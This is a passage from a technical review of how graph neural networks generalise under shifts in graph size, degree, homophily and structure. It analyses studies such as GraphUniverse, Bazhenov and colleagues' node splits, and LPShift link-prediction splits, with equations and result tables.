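Deeper students generalised worse, which fits the theory because 2-patterns divide nodes into many more classes than 1-patterns do. The clearest figures come from a different task, predicting the size of the largest clique (a set of nodes that are all linked to one another). Yehudai and colleagues scattered points at random in a unit square and linked those less than 0.3 apart. They trained on graphs of 40 to 50 points and tested on graphs of 100. With the same linking distance, nodes in the test graphs have about twice as many neighbours, and the loss rose from 402 with one layer to 2,325 with three. Dividing the distance by $\sqrt{2}$ restores the expected degree, and the loss was then 96 with one layer and 119 with three. Matching the degrees therefore removed most of the error and nearly all of its increase with depth. It did not solve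 the task, and a GNN of fixed depth is unlikely to do so, since finding the largest clique is NP-hard.

Yehudai and colleagues trained graph neural networks to count links on preferential attachment graphs of 10 to 50 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 500. Preferential attachment is a model of social networks in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones. Each new node added four links, so the average degree approaches eight as the graph grows, while the degrees of the hubs, the best-connected nodes, keep increasing. Networks with two or three layers performed worse as the graphs grew. An experiment that holds only the average degree constant can therefore still introduce new local structure through the hubs.

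Whether a large graph counts as a bigger version of a small one also depends on the network. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, make this precise by choosing which small and large inputs to treat as equivalent. For example, a list of numbers can be extended by appending zeros, which leaves the sum unchanged, or by repeating every entry equally often, which leaves the mean unchanged. They prove that a model carries over between sizes if it gives equivalent inputs the same output and varies continuously between nearby inputs. Yehudai and colleagues' student networks add up neighbours, so the number of neighbours affects their output. Wittig and colleagues, whose shortest-path networks take minima, found no rise in error between 64 and 1,024 nodes, whether or not the degrees grew.

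### Families of graphs with persistent communities

Graphs from $G(n,p)$ have no communities, whereas the labels in many real networks follow groups of similar nodes. Earlier generators produced communities but made single graphs. "Community 3" in one graph had no connection with community 3 in the next, so a network trained on the first could not label the second. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) generate families of graphs in which the communities persist, which allows inductive tests. They released the generator in September 2025 and revised the paper in 2026, when it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR.

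The generator works at three levels. At the top is a "universe" of communities, ten by default. Each community keeps a typical feature vector, a tendency towards high or low degree, and a set of preferences for linking to the other communities. A "family" then sets ranges for properties such as homophily, average degree and number of nodes. For each graph, the program draws values from these ranges, picks some of the communities (four to six by default), and links nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability

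$$P_{ij} = \min\big(1,\ \theta_i\,\theta_j\,P[c(i), c(j)]\big)$$

Here $c(i)$ is the community of node $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a factor that gives some nodes many more links than others. The matrix $P$ holds the communities' linking preferences, adjusted to set the homophily, which is the share of links that fall within communities, and then scaled to the target average degree. With five equal-sized communities and a target homophily of 0.5, for example, two nodes from the same community are on average four times as likely to be linked as two nodes from different ones. The program then adds links to join any disconnected pieces.

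Van Langendonck and colleagues generated 100 families of 30 graphs with every parameter set at random to check that the settings work independently. Homophily and average degree followed their targets closely, with slight deviations at extreme settings.

The two tasks are assigning each node to its community and counting the triangles in a graph. Only triangle counting has a rule for the correct answer that stays the same under every shift. In community detection, the labels come first and the links depend on them, so raising the homophily changes what can be inferred about a node's label from its neighbours. This is partly a concept shift under the definitions of Gui and colleagues.

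### Shifts in homophily and degree

Van Langendonck and colleagues trained nine architectures on graph families with low, medium or high values of a property, choosing the settings for each by validation accuracy. They then tested the models on new families from the same universe, with homophily shifted by 0.1, average degree by 4, or graph size by 200 nodes, where such a shift was possible.

No architecture was robust in general. The same shift could help or harm depending on the training graphs. For some models, an increase in homophily lowered accuracy after training at low homophily but raised it after training at medium homophily. GIN was very sensitive to changes in degree when trained on low-degree graphs. GraphSAGE, which was designed for use on unseen nodes, lost accuracy when it was trained at low homophily and tested at higher homophily. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude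 that many models do well by specialising narrowly in the conditions they trained on.

The paper calls the GraphSAGE result counterintuitive, but the task itself may partly explain it. With four to six communities of equal size, links drawn without regard to community would give a homophily of roughly 0.2. In the low-homophily families, where homophily is between 0 and 0.1, nodes link to their own community less often than chance, which helps predict their labels. Adding 0.1 brings the graphs closer to chance, where a node's neighbours reveal less about its label. Even a model trained on the shifted graphs might then do worse. The accuracy drop combines this loss of information with any failure to generalise, and separating the two would require training a second model on the shifted family.

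### Transductive and inductive rankings

In the same study, some architectures ranked differently in transductive tests on a single graph than in inductive tests on new graphs. GPS, which combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes, was at or near the top in both. Two baselines without message passing, DeepSet and GraphMLP, were at the bottom in both. GIN did very well transductively and poorly inductively, while the reverse was true of Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which generalises message passing by learning a transformation for each link. Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that GIN may have memorised the structure of the single graph.

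H2GCN and ChebNet, which have a record of doing well at low homophily, beat the standard models on single graphs with a homophily of 0.05 to 0.25, but neither kept a clear advantage on unseen graphs. High homophily and high degree also improved accuracy more in the transductive tests than on unseen graphs, so a single-graph benchmark may exaggerate how much these properties matter.

The inductive and transductive experiments also differ in their training data. By default, the inductive models train on 700 graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, or roughly 87,500 labelled nodes, while the transductive models train on 700 labelled nodes in one graph of 1,000. That graph contains all ten communities, whereas each inductive graph contains four to six. An architecture that needs a lot of data would rise in the inductive ranking simply because it has more data there, so GIN's fall is weaker evidence of memorisation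 than it first appears. It is still good evidence that a transductive ranking does not reliably predict performance on new graphs.

### Communities and triangles in larger graphs

In the size tests, the networks were trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes. Accuracy on community detection fell by only about 2%. GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion also had small drops, which Van Langendonck and colleagues attribute to the parts of these models that depend on the whole graph, such as attention and positional encodings. The result agrees with the student-teacher experiments, because the range of average degrees stayed the same as the graphs grew, so nodes in large and small graphs had much the same surroundings.

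For triangle counting, by contrast, only GPS, Neural Sheaf Diffusion and GIN learned the task on the small graphs. GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion maintained their performance on larger graphs, although Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory on the largest. GIN failed on the larger graphs, and Van Langendonck and colleagues take this as a sign that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the graph sizes in the training data.

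Another possible explanation is that GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion received positional encodings and GIN did not. One of the two available encodings records how likely a random walk is to be back at its starting node after a given number of steps. A walk can return after exactly three steps only by going round a triangle, so this encoding nearly gives the answer. Without such an encoding, GIN probably relied on features that correlate with triangles, such as node degrees.

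Those cues can change their meaning with size. In $G(n,p)$ with average degree $d$, the expected number of triangles is about

$$\binom{n}{3}p^3 \approx \frac{d^3}{6}$$

which does not depend on the number of nodes. Suppose a network learns to add a fixed amount per node for a given degree. Going from an average of 125 nodes to an average of 625 would multiply its answer by five, while the true count stayed the same. The numbers would differ in GraphUniverse, where some nodes have far more links than others, but the same problem can arise. If this is what happened, GIN's failure has a different origin from the failures of the students. They had a task that they could solve from d-patterns, and they met new patterns. GIN met largely familiar patterns, but those patterns alone do not determine how many triangles there are.

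### Comparison with real datasets

Results on generated graphs are of limited use if models rank differently on real graphs. Van Langendonck and colleagues tested this on five real collections, four of molecules and one of film collaborations. For each collection, they measured the ranges of graph size, average degree, homophily and number of communities, then generated a family of graphs with the same ranges. They used atom types as the communities in molecules. The film networks have no node features, so they formed communities by grouping nodes with similar degrees and clustering coefficients. They also made a second imitation of each collection, a single graph of 1,000 nodes with average property values, in the style of the earlier generator GraphWorld.

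They then ranked the architectures on each real collection's own task and on community detection in its two imitations. Without the two weak baselines, which always ranked last and so inflate any agreement, the GraphUniverse rankings correlated positively with the real ones for every collection. About half of the correlations for the GraphWorld-style graphs were negative.

This is encouraging, particularly because the real tasks, such as predicting a property of a molecule, have little to do with finding communities. But without the baselines only seven architectures remain, and a correlation between rankings of seven items is noisy. The comparison also concerns only how models rank under ordinary testing, so it gives no evidence that a shift of 0.1 in homophily would reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount on real graphs as on generated ones.

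The generator produces only non-overlapping communities of equal size, though Van Langendonck and colleagues say an extension could change this. A more basic limit is that it offers no direct control over triangles, stars or geometric arrangements. They acknowledge that this could favour architectures suited to community structure.

### Hubs in learned dynamics

Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, examine the effect of hubs directly. Their task is to predict how a number attached to each node changes over time, such as the probability that a person has an infection. The rate of change has the form

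$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f(x_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} g(x_i)\,h(x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the state of node $i$ and the sum runs over its neighbours. A neural ordinary differential equation replaces $f$, $g$ and $h$ with small neural networks and learns them from examples of the states over time. Like a message-passing GNN, it will run on any graph. Laber and colleagues give their model exactly the form of the true equations, which makes this a best case.

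They generated data from five systems: the spread of an infection, a chemical reaction, gene regulation, population growth and brain activity. For each system and type of graph, they trained a model on one graph of 64 nodes, with 256 random starting states, and tested it on 100 graphs at each size up to 8,192 nodes. The average degree was always 10. They varied clustering and the exponent $\gamma$ of the degree distribution, where a lower exponent means more uneven degrees.

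With $\gamma = 3.9$, which gave the most even degrees in the study, error barely rose with size for any of the systems. With $\gamma = 3.0$, it rose substantially for gene regulation, population growth and brain activity. With $\gamma = 2.1$, it stayed low only for infections. Clustering had little effect on these results. By a standard estimate, the largest degree grows in proportion to $n^{1/(\gamma-1)}$. Going from 64 to 8,192 nodes multiplies it by about 80 when $\gamma = 2.1$ but only by about 5 when $\gamma = 3.9$.

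Laber and colleagues' explanation is that hubs reach states that never occurred in training. In the population model, $f(x) = -0.5x^2$, $g(x) = 1$ and $h(x) = \sqrt{x}$. When the system has settled, the rate of change is zero, so a node with $k_i$ neighbours satisfies

$$0.5\,x_i^2 = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \sqrt{x_j} \approx k_i s \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i \approx \sqrt{2 k_i s}$$

where $s$ is the average of $\sqrt{x_j}$ over neighbours, which they take to be about the same for all nodes. A node with 100 times as many neighbours therefore settles at about ten times the value. The gene model follows the same square-root rule, and in the brain model the state grows in direct proportion to degree. The infection model is safe because a probability cannot exceed 1. An earlier study by Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin fits this account. They found that such models generalised to larger random graphs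 with even degrees but not to starting states outside the training range.

Laber and colleagues' explanation fits the chemical reaction less well. There the hubs' states shrink towards zero instead of growing, yet error still rose on the most uneven graphs. This may be because small errors in the learned $h$ add up over a hub's many neighbours. Laber and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture, and each result is based on a single training graph, where the size of the largest hub depends partly on chance.

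The failures can also be hard to notice if a user checks only that the predictions converge. On large uneven graphs, the learned systems still settled into stable states, but often not those of the true system.

Laber and colleagues also trained models on graphs with $\gamma = 3.0$ and moderate clustering, then varied both properties in the test graphs. At 64 nodes, error stayed level or fell when the test graphs had more even degrees and less clustering, and rose when they had less even degrees or more clustering. At 8,192 nodes, error on graphs with degrees at least as even as in training stayed low only for the infection model. For the other four systems, error rose at every setting, most where degrees were less even than in training.

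## Splitting the nodes of real networks

The main study of structural splits in real networks is by Bazhenov and colleagues (2023), who divided the nodes of eight networks by popularity, closeness to a hub and local density. Accuracy fell in nearly every case, but the loss ranged from almost nothing to 31%.

### Popularity, locality and density

All three splits use the sorted design, in which the model trains within one half of the nodes and the test covers the 40% at the far end of the ranking. The popularity split ranks nodes by PageRank, a measure of importance that satisfies

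$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha\,p$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The value $\pi_i$ is the share of time a random walker spends at node $i$ in the long run. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a node drawn from the distribution $p$. In ordinary PageRank, $p$ is uniform over the nodes.

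The split imitates the practice of labelling popular items first, as a search engine might do with its most visited pages. Bazhenov and colleagues found the same bias in OGB-Arxiv, a citation dataset with older papers in the training set and newer ones in the test set. The bias arises because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

The locality split uses personalised PageRank, which has the same formula but puts all of $p$ on one node, so the walker always jumps back to that node. Bazhenov and colleagues chose the node with the highest ordinary PageRank. The split imitates a crawler that finds web pages by following links, or a researcher who finds users through their friends. Counting links from the starting node would be simpler, but the number of nodes at each distance can grow exponentially, which makes it hard to cut the network into parts of a chosen size.

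*Shift-Robust GNNs* (2021) had already used personalised PageRank to build localised training sets. It fixed the number of training nodes in each class beforehand, whereas the 2023 splits let the mix of classes change.

The density split trains on nodes with high clustering coefficients and tests on nodes with low ones. Unlike the other two splits, it does not imitate a particular labelling practice.

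The six-node graph (the triangle A-B-C with the tail C-D-E-F) shows how the scores differ, with $\alpha = 0.15$ and the personalised walk starting at C.

| Node | PageRank | Personalised PageRank | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.157 | 0.179 | 1 |
| B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 1 |
| C | 0.230 | 0.363 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0 |
| E | 0.185 | 0.095 | 0 |
| F | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0 |

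The popularity split would train on C, D and E. E ranks above A because a walker at F can only return to E. The locality and density splits would both train on A, B and C, although they measure different things.

The splits overlap in a similar way in real networks. In three of their networks, Bazhenov and colleagues found that the popularity split changed the degree distribution most, but left the mix of classes and the distances between nodes about the same. The locality split made the OOD nodes nearly twice as far from one another as the ID nodes. It also shifted degrees, and it changed the mix of classes more than either of the other splits.

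### How much accuracy fell

The model was a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard message-passing design that takes a weighted sum over neighbours, trained with ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The eight datasets were three citation networks, two co-author networks and three networks of products that people buy together, ranging from about 3,000 to 2.4 million nodes. Seven of them are homophilous networks that the field has used for years.

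| Network | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonComputer | 10.0% | 22.0% | 7.9% |
| AmazonPhoto | 8.5% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| CoauthorCS | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 3.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| CoraML | 3.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| CiteSeer | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.4% |
| PubMed | 3.2% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| OGB-Products | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Average | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

These are relative losses, not percentage points. On CoraML's locality split, for example, accuracy fell from 84.47% to 72.13%, a loss of 12.3 points, or 14.6% of the starting value. On AmazonPhoto the loss was 29.0 points. Across the six networks with usable accuracies, the average drop was 4.4 points for popularity, 14.7 for locality and 6.4 for density.

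Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that the density split is harder than the popularity split, but this conclusion depends on the result for one network, CoraML. Accuracy dropped more under the popularity split on five of the eight networks, and without CoraML the average drop is 4.5% for popularity and 3.9% for density. Part of CoraML's drop under the density split may also come from an unusually easy ID test, since the model labelled 93% of the ID nodes correctly in that split, compared with 84% to 86% in the other two.

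The locality result depends heavily on how much of the network the model trains on. Bazhenov and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller OOD portions:

| OOD share of nodes | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

With a 10% OOD portion, the model had trained on nearly every region, and it did better on distant nodes than on nearby ones in four of the eight networks. The density split showed the opposite trend because its test set kept only the most extreme nodes, and the loss on AmazonComputer rose from 8% to 31%.

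A plausible reason for the large locality losses is that the training and test nodes have different mixes of classes. In a homophilous network, nodes of the same class tend to lie near each other, so a product category can fall mostly outside the training region. The model then has few examples of that category to learn from, even if its nodes have ordinary local structure. Fixing the class counts, as *Shift-Robust GNNs* did, would show how much of the loss this explains, but Bazhenov and colleagues did not run that test.

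On OGB-Products, the popularity and locality results are almost identical at every portion size, so the two splits may have selected nearly the same nodes. If $\alpha$ is small, a random walker travels far between jumps and spends much of its time at hubs wherever it started, so personalised PageRank measures popularity as well as closeness.

### Comparing remedies

Bazhenov and colleagues compared ERM with five alternatives. Mixup trains on blends of examples. EERM, an invariance method, creates altered versions of the graph and uses them as training groups. DANN and CORAL are domain-alignment methods. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same model, each trained from a different random start. The table gives each method's average rank by accuracy on the OOD test nodes, where 1 is best. The first number covers all seven networks in the comparison, and the number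 in brackets excludes CoauthorPhysics.

| Method | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2.6 (2.2) | 2.3 (2.2) | 2.0 (1.7) |
| Mixup | 2.1 (2.3) | 2.4 (2.7) | 3.3 (2.8) |
| EERM | 3.9 (3.8) | 3.3 (3.5) | 4.3 (4.5) |
| ERM | 4.0 (3.7) | 4.1 (4.0) | 4.0 (3.8) |
| DANN | 4.3 (4.7) | 4.1 (4.2) | 3.6 (4.0) |
| CORAL | 4.1 (4.3) | 4.7 (4.5) | 3.9 (4.2) |

The published accuracies for ERM and the ensemble on CoauthorPhysics are identical to those on CoauthorCS, and the average ranks include the repeated figures. The two networks cannot have had the same results, since the paper reports different drops for them elsewhere. Without CoauthorPhysics, the ensemble ranks first on all three splits, while Mixup still ranks first on ID nodes.

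In both versions, EERM, DANN and CORAL did about as well as ERM. Average ranks hide some large failures. On AmazonComputer's popularity split, Mixup was 67% accurate on the OOD nodes, compared with 83% for ERM. The comparison is also weaker because Bazhenov and colleagues used their own software to run ERM and the ensemble, but the GOOD benchmark's software to run the other four methods.

The ensemble's advantage over ERM was largest for locality. Averaged over the six networks with usable figures, it was 3.0 points on OOD nodes, compared with 1.2 for density and 0.6 for popularity.

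Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the architecture of the ERM model to make a node's vector less dependent on its neighbours. They replaced the first of its three message-passing layers with an ordinary layer that treats each node separately, added connections that skip layers, and used GraphSAGE layers instead of GCN layers. Excluding CoauthorPhysics again, the new model did better on OOD nodes in four networks and about equally well in two, for both popularity and density. For locality, it did better in two networks, about equally well in two and much worse in two, with accuracy on AmazonComputer falling from 73% to 64%.

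### Whether uncertainty reveals the shift

A model that loses accuracy on unfamiliar nodes would still be useful if it assigned them high uncertainty. A system could then pass those cases to a human expert, as Yandex Research suggests. Bazhenov and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Their detection score is the chance, in percent, that a random OOD node has higher uncertainty than a random ID node, so guessing would score 50.

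The average scores were 81 for popularity, 86 for locality and 52 for density. Bazhenov and colleagues explain the low density score by the fact that standard GNNs cannot count triangles. If that were the full explanation, every network should score about 50, but the scores range from 36 to 82:

| Network | Loss of accuracy (density) | Detection score | Score with changed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
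| CoraML | 17.1% | 82 | 68 |
| CiteSeer | 8.4% | 67 | 61 |
| PubMed | 0.8% | 59 | 52 |
| CoauthorCS | 4.9% | 51 | 57 |
| AmazonComputer | 7.9% | 44 | 59 |
| AmazonPhoto | 3.6% | 41 | 51 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 1.4% | 38 | 44 |
| OGB-Products | 0.1% | 36 | – |

A score of 36 is about as informative as a score of 64, because it means the model was usually more confident about the OOD nodes than about the in-distribution nodes. The average is 52 because signals in opposite directions cancel out. A GCN may be unable to measure clustering directly, but its output clearly depends on something that varies with clustering.

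Degree is a good candidate, because the low-density half contains both hubs and nodes with a single link. A GCN weights the vector from node $j$ to node $i$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

and treats each node as one of its own neighbours. Suppose that every node carries the signal 1 and that all the neighbours in question have nine links. A hub with 99 links then receives a total of 3.14, and a node with one link receives 0.72. If these totals were the margin between two classes, the model would give the likelier class a probability of 96% at the hub and 67% at the other node, even though the signal is the same everywhere.

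This would account for the high popularity scores, since the OOD nodes in those splits have few links. It also fits the density scores, which are below 50 only for the four networks with the most links per node and highest for the three citation networks, which have the fewest. The low-density half of the citation networks probably consists mainly of nodes with little evidence around them, while in the other networks it probably contains more hubs.

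Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion about several methods that spread signals over a graph. They treated nodes with low PageRank as OOD, removed them from the graph during training, and found that many methods did well only because their spreading step favours high-degree nodes, regardless of how good the uncertainty estimate is. Their own method was less sensitive to the PageRank shift, but did best on average over seven kinds of shift, including one by homophily.

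The changed architecture partly tests the role of degree, because a GraphSAGE layer usually takes a plain mean over neighbours, which removes the effect in the example. Average detection across seven networks fell from 80 to 59 on the popularity split. On the density split, the scores that had been below 50 rose, and the three highest fell. One would expect both results if degree produced much of the signal, but Bazhenov and colleagues made three changes at once, so the mean may not be the only cause.

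They interpret the result differently, as evidence of a trade-off between a model's accuracy on OOD nodes and its ability to detect them. The locality split provides two counterexamples, AmazonPhoto and AmazonComputer, where the changed model was worse at both.

Entropy may also respond to how hard a node is to classify. CoraML has both the largest drop in accuracy and the highest detection score in the table, while OGB-Products has almost no drop and the lowest score. If a model classifies unusual nodes well, its predictions for them are likely to have low entropy. The drop in accuracy and the detection score are only loosely related, however, since the locality split on CoauthorCS reduced accuracy by only 1.2% but gave a detection score of 86.

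### Why ensemble members agree

Deep ensembles offer another way to measure uncertainty, through disagreement among their members. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks predicts $\mu_m(x)$ and their average is $\mu(x)$, the disagreement is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found that this quantity was very small on all eight datasets tested. Ensembles of five networks typically raised the probability of the correct answers by less than 1% in classification and about 5% in regression, compared with roughly 20% in earlier work on images. Most of the improvement came from more accurate predictions, not better estimates of uncertainty.

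Averaging the members' weights into a single network generally made it worse than a single member, so the members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse and relate it to the way message passing makes linked nodes similar. They measure how much predictions $z$ change across links by the energy

$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

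If all members fit the training labels exactly and their average energy is at most $\rho$, the total disagreement over all nodes satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least energy that any predictions need to fit the training labels. The number $\lambda_U$ is small when test nodes are poorly connected to training nodes. For ten test nodes that each have one link, to a training node of their own, $\lambda_U = 1$. For ten test nodes in a chain with a training node at one end, it is about 0.022, so the same spare energy allows about 45 times as much disagreement.

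This may explain why Bazhenov and colleagues' ensembles worked best on the locality split, where the test nodes lie far from the training nodes. Disagreement between ensemble members was also the best detector of the locality shift on average, scoring 98 on CiteSeer compared with 90 for a single model's entropy. However, the inequality only sets a maximum on how much the members can differ, so they may still agree where a large difference is possible.

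### A density split in reverse

Vieira and colleagues tested two larger networks with a reversed version of Bazhenov and colleagues' density split, though they describe it as the same split. They put the nodes with the highest clustering coefficients in the test set, the next highest in the validation set and the lowest in the training set. On Artnetviews, a regression task, the ensemble's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.599 on the original split to 0.360 on the density split. On Tolokers2, a classification task, average precision fell from 0.617 to 0.474. The ensemble raised the probability of the correct answers by less than 3% on Artnetviews and less than 1% on Tolokers2, so combining models helped little even where errors had grown.

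The direction of the split matters because dense nodes may be easier or harder to label than sparse ones, whatever the training set. On CoraML, the 2023 split trained on dense nodes and tested on sparse ones. The dense nodes seem to be easier, so accuracy fell both because the structure was unfamiliar and because the test nodes were harder. In the reversed split, the test nodes would be easier, which would hide part of the loss caused by unfamiliar structure.

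Vieira and colleagues' 2026 figures compare two separately trained models, one trained and tested on the original split and the other on the density split, so the differences include the effect of learning from different nodes. Both metrics also depend on the test set, since $R^2$ falls if the true values vary less and average precision falls if positive cases are rarer. The results are evidence that dense neighbourhoods can be difficult for a model trained on sparse ones, but the size of the differences is not comparable with the 5.5% average from 2023.

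Other researchers have used the splits for their original purpose, to provide harder test data. *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025), for instance, uses splits based on PageRank and clustering coefficients to test a method for adapting a trained GNN to new nodes without labels.

### Splits by degree

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* introduced GRL-Safety in May 2026, and this benchmark provides the broadest recent evidence on popularity. It sorts nodes by degree, trains on nodes from the top 60%, validates on the next 20% and tests on the bottom 20%. It covers 12 methods and 13 networks, though not every combination, and reports drops in percentage points.

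GraphMAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden node features before training on labels, had the smallest average drop across six of the networks, 6.75 points. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use links but no features, had the largest drops. Node2vec lost 32 points on the citation network DBLP and 25 on the product network SportsFit, where GraphSAGE lost 15. These two methods have little information about a node with few links, while a GNN can still use the node's own features.

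The loss also varies greatly between networks. GFT, a model pretrained on many graphs, lost 1.4 points on PubMed and 17.9 on arXiv. On AmazonRatings, GraphSAGE did 2.9 points better on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones. Node2vec labelled only 38% of the high-degree nodes there correctly, so the links seem to be of little use for predicting the labels, and having few links does little harm.

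Pretraining complicates the comparison because GraphMAE and the other pretrained methods were pretrained on nine graphs, including Cora, PubMed, arXiv and WikiCS. Degree tests on those four networks therefore use low-degree nodes that were already in the pretraining data, although without their labels.

GRL-Safety also includes a fairness test that comes close to a control. It trains models on each dataset's usual split, then compares their performance on the fifth of test nodes with the most links and the fifth with the fewest. Most methods did better on the high-degree nodes in the four networks it highlights, and GFT's gap on WikiCS was 14.6 points. Low-degree nodes can therefore be much harder even when they aren't deliberately kept out of training, and a drop under the degree split includes that difficulty. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers would have to test the same low-degree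 nodes after training with similar nodes and again after training without them.

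## Splitting the links of real networks

The simplest way to predict a link with a GNN is to compare the two nodes' vectors, but this leaves out where the nodes are relative to each other. In a ring of six nodes with identical features, every node has the same vector, so every pair gets the same score, even though nodes two steps apart share a neighbour and nodes on opposite sides do not.

Shared neighbours are often good evidence of a link, as when two people have friends in common. *Revisiting Link Prediction: A Data Perspective* identifies local closeness in the graph, global closeness and feature similarity as three factors behind links, and finds that global closeness helps only where local closeness is lacking. Specialised link predictors therefore give the GNN information about the pair. SEAL marks the two nodes and runs a GNN on the subgraph around them, NCNC uses their shared neighbours,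 and LPFormer is a transformer that learns how the two nodes relate. Splitting links by the structure around each pair changes the information that these models add between training and test.

### Three scores and two thresholds

Revolinsky and colleagues call their threshold method LPShift. They first posted it in 2024 and published it at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025. It sorts existing links by one of three scores:

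$$\text{CN}(u,v) = |N(u) \cap N(v)|, \qquad \text{PA}(u,v) = d_u d_v, \qquad \text{SP}(u,v) = \frac{1}{\ell(u,v)}$$

The common-neighbours score (CN) counts the neighbours that $u$ and $v$ share. Preferential attachment (PA) multiplies their degrees. The shortest-path score (SP) uses $\ell(u,v)$, the length of the shortest path between the nodes after deleting the link between them, since otherwise every linked pair would be at distance 1.

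For example, if a node G linked to A and C is added to the six-node graph (the triangle A-B-C with the tail C-D-E-F), A and C share the neighbours B and G, so their CN score is 2. A has three neighbours and C has four, so their PA score is 12. Without the link A-C, the shortest path between them has two links, so their SP score is 1/2. The link C-D has a CN score of 0, and its SP score is also 0 because deleting it leaves no path between C and D.

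The forward split (0, 1, 2) puts links with no common neighbour in training, links with one in validation and links with two or more in the test set. In the example, C-D, D-E and E-F go to training, A-B, B-C, A-G and C-G to validation, and A-C to the test set. The backward split (2, 1, 0) trains on links with two or more common neighbours and tests on links with none. Other splits use different thresholds, such as (0, 2, 4). CN and PA each have three settings per direction and SP has two, which makes 16 splits per network. One of the three networks, ogbl-ddi, is too dense for the SP splits, so the published results cover 44 splits instead of 48.

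Removing the validation and test links from the training graph creates a mismatch between training and testing, even under a random split. *FakeEdge* (2022) points out that training links are present in the graph while the model learns from them, but test links are absent when it predicts them, and that this lowers performance.

The forward (0, 1, 2) split removes much more. In the example, only the chain C-D-E-F remains, and A and C no longer share a neighbour. This loss of common neighbours happens in any graph. If linked nodes $u$ and $v$ share a neighbour $w$, then $u$ and $w$ share the neighbour $v$, so $u$-$w$ cannot be a training link either. A model restricted to the training graph therefore has no access to any of the common neighbours that put a link in the test set.

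### Non-links that resemble links

A test of link prediction also needs unlinked pairs, and researchers usually draw these at random, which makes the task too easy. Two random nodes in a large sparse network rarely share a neighbour, so a test pair that shares even one is very likely to be linked. Degree also helps to separate links from non-links, because a node with 100 links appears in 100 times as many links as a node with one, but a random draw of nodes picks both equally often. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, found that a method using only degree can be nearly optimal in such tests. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), a version of the PA score ranked a link above a random non-link 97.6% of the time. This fell to 55.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the non-links had similar degrees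 to the links.

LPShift chooses its non-links with HeaRT, a stricter method from *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023). For each test link, HeaRT keeps one of the two nodes and replaces the other, using scores such as common neighbours to find plausible non-links. *TGSBM* (2026) also uses HeaRT but notes that it lowers the scores of all methods and can change how the methods rank.

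Revolinsky and colleagues use common neighbours and personalised PageRank to choose 250 non-links for each test link. They rank each test link among its non-links and measure performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank. A perfect model scores 100%, a random order gives about 2.4%, and placing every link last gives 0.4%.

### Results on three networks

Of the three networks, ogbl-collab links researchers who have worked together, ogbl-ppa links associated proteins, and ogbl-ddi links interacting drugs. The table gives the average MRR in percent over the forward splits, then over the backward splits. Resource allocation (RA) is a heuristic that needs no training. It adds up $1/d_w$ over the common neighbours $w$ of two nodes, where $d_w$ is the number of links $w$ has, so a shared neighbour with few links counts for more.

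| Network and score | RA | GCN | NCNC | LPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collab, CN | 30.6 / 7.1 | 17.2 / 5.6 | 11.5 / 6.8 | 14.2 / 4.7 |
| collab, SP | 33.9 / 0.7 | 14.1 / 4.3 | 16.4 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 2.5 |
| collab, PA | 29.2 / 39.8 | 15.1 / 17.1 | 13.9 / 19.4 | 16.6 / 23.1 |
| ppa, CN | 4.5 / 0.9 | 8.2 / 2.3 | 8.4 / 6.7 | 3.5 / 4.7 |
| ppa, PA | 3.3 / 6.1 | 4.2 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 8.7 | 9.1 / 9.7 |
| ddi, CN | 4.3 / 0.5 | 4.6 / 1.2 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 3.5 |
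| ddi, PA | 3.8 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 9.1 | 1.2 / 10.3 |

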